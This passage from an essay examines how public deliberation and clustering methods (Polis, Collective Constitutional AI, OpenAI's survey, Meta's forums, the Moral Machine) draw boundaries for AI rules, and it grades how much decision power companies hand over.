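| Favour children | 90% | 50% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Favour those who have waited longest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

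With two groups, the principle about waiting scores higher. If the software treated all 1,000 people as one group, the principle about children would score higher, at 0.74 to 0.70. Polis chooses the number of groups with a formula that measures how cleanly the votes separate. This prevents the organisers from picking the number that suits them, but somebody still had to choose the formula.

Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles. On a standard test it showed less bias than a comparison model trained on the company's own principles, and it did about as well at language and mathematics. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) note in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic removed duplicates and slightly reworded the principles before training, and later used one of them, on respect for people with disabilities, for a commercial model.

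CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* argues that decisions about AI otherwise fall to a small percentage of the people they are likely to affect. The exercise included far more people than a meeting at Anthropic would have, but they were Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. A user in Nairobi or a hospital in Madrid had no part in it.

OpenAI's survey reached more countries but gave participants less control over the subject, because they could only react to prompts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI also decided which of their disagreements with the Model Spec should lead to changes. It accepted some, but did not act on participants' greater tolerance for political messages tailored to particular audiences, which it considered too risky, or for erotica for consenting adults, which it said needed more work. These decisions may well have been wise, but they show that participants'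 views were only advisory.

The follow-up in 2026 was CoVal, an OpenAI research dataset of people's rankings of answers and the criteria they used to judge them. Dong and colleagues tested their voting rules on 319 cases from it. In 50 of these, accepting every answer with majority approval would have let through at least one that a minority could have vetoed under the researchers' basic rule. In 175, at least one of the four answers had everybody's approval. That is encouraging for people who hope to find common ground without splitting into separate domains, but participants didn't have to flag answers they disliked, so some who were counted as approving an answer may have disliked it without saying so.

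Meta has held larger events. Democracy Technologies reports that 6,300 people deliberated in 23 languages in December 2022 about bullying in virtual reality, and that Meta planned to use the same method for a forum on generative AI. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team ran the 2022 event, with a commitment that the results could be published whatever they were. Using outside organisers makes it harder for a company to steer the discussion. Meta still chose the topic, and Ovadya and colleagues report that its forums on AI only inform the company's decisions.

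### Can data find the boundaries?

If people's answers fall into natural groups, a computer might be able to draw the boundaries without negotiation. The best-known attempt to group countries by their moral opinions about AI is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Players chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare, for example one child or two elderly people. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

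For each of 130 countries with enough players, they calculated nine scores, such as how strongly people preferred to save the young. They then merged the most similar countries step by step and described three large clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

The calculation required several choices that the data did not determine. A smaller example with invented scores shows two of them. Suppose four countries each rate, from 0 to 10, how much priority a triage system should give to children and to people who have waited longest.

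| Country | Priority for children | Priority for those who have waited longest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 5 |

The groups depend on what counts as being similar.

| How one measures similarity | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between the scores | A with B, C with D |
| The same, but waiting counts double | A with C, B with D |
| Ratio of the two scores | A with D, B and C each alone |

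Straight-line distance shows whether countries feel equally strongly about each question, while the ratio shows whether they would make the same trade-off between children and people who have waited. By the ratio, A and D are the most alike, although no two countries are further apart in straight-line distance. Either measure is reasonable, and a negotiator from country A who can see the scores knows which one would give her the most agreeable partners.

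Somebody also has to decide when to stop merging countries. With straight-line distance, one could leave all four separate, stop at two pairs or combine them all. The Moral Machine's procedure likewise produces a tree that runs from 130 separate countries to a single cluster. Statistical tests can suggest where to cut such a tree, but they can disagree, and none measures whether three specifications would be fairer than two or ten.

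Using countries as the starting units was another choice, and it meant the method could not put young people from France and Japan in one cluster and their grandparents in another, even if their votes had split by age. The players were volunteers, and disproportionately young, male and well educated.

The answers may not mean the same thing everywhere, either. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries about common principles of AI ethics. The experts adapted these principles to local circumstances, for example by treating privacy as collective and relational rather than individual. Two countries could therefore give "privacy" the same score and want different specifications. The sample is far too small to show what any country thinks, but the finding is a good reason to be careful with clusters based on single words.

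The main limitation of grouping countries by opinion is that countries with similar opinions may not share the same consequences. The Moral Machine placed France in the Southern cluster, with much of Latin America, and Germany in the Western one. But France and Germany are neighbours on the same electricity network, so a fault in one country's grid software could affect the other within seconds, while France and Brazil share no power lines. Opinion clusters would therefore be a poor guide to dividing up the grid.

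Dong and colleagues used the Moral Machine data differently, keeping everybody in one group and looking for policies that all of them could accept. They ran 60 tests with 137 voters, and every test had at least one policy acceptable to all. But they generated each simulated voter's list of acceptable policies from that voter's moral preferences, so the unanimity depends partly on how much each voter was willing to accept.

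### Grading who decides

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power a company or government has handed over. They call the body that would otherwise decide alone the "unilateral authority". If that authority is an AI company, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Advises | Whether to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer |
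| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company rejects them by a procedure fixed in advance | When to ask, what to ask and whether to use its veto |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions | When to ask and what to ask |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met | The condition and the subject |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Which subjects it hands over |

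They describe Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1, because the public's principles informed the model's development. If Anthropic had set its criteria for editing and accepting those principles in advance, it could have reached Level 2. OpenAI's survey also fits Level 1. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts reach Level 4, while its broader policy advice is only Level 1. However, the board was not designed to represent Meta's users, so even a high level does not show that power has moved to the right people.

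A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative. They see the strongest case for giving up power when a decision affects outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Electricity cuts meet all three conditions, and Ovadya and colleagues mention AI that helps to run utility-scale infrastructure.

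The scale is useful for studying boundaries because it separates power over rules from power over the process. A developer could let patients and staff set a binding limit on missed emergencies, which would be Level 3, but still decide alone that ambulance dispatch was a different domain, which would be Level 0. A report that gave the company one overall grade would hide this difference.

In the framework, every democratic process starts with a remit, which defines the question, and a constituent population, from which the participants come. These are the two boundaries of a partition. Even a Level 5 system, which can change how it makes decisions within its domain, needs someone to give it that domain and a population before it can start.

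A developer could give up some control over the boundary by applying Level 4 to the boundary itself. For example, it might promise that if a hospital's triage system diverted more than 50 ambulances a month, the neighbouring hospitals would automatically join the negotiation over the system's limits. Those hospitals would then not have to rely on the developer's goodwill when admitting them was inconvenient, though they would have good reason to ask who chose the threshold.
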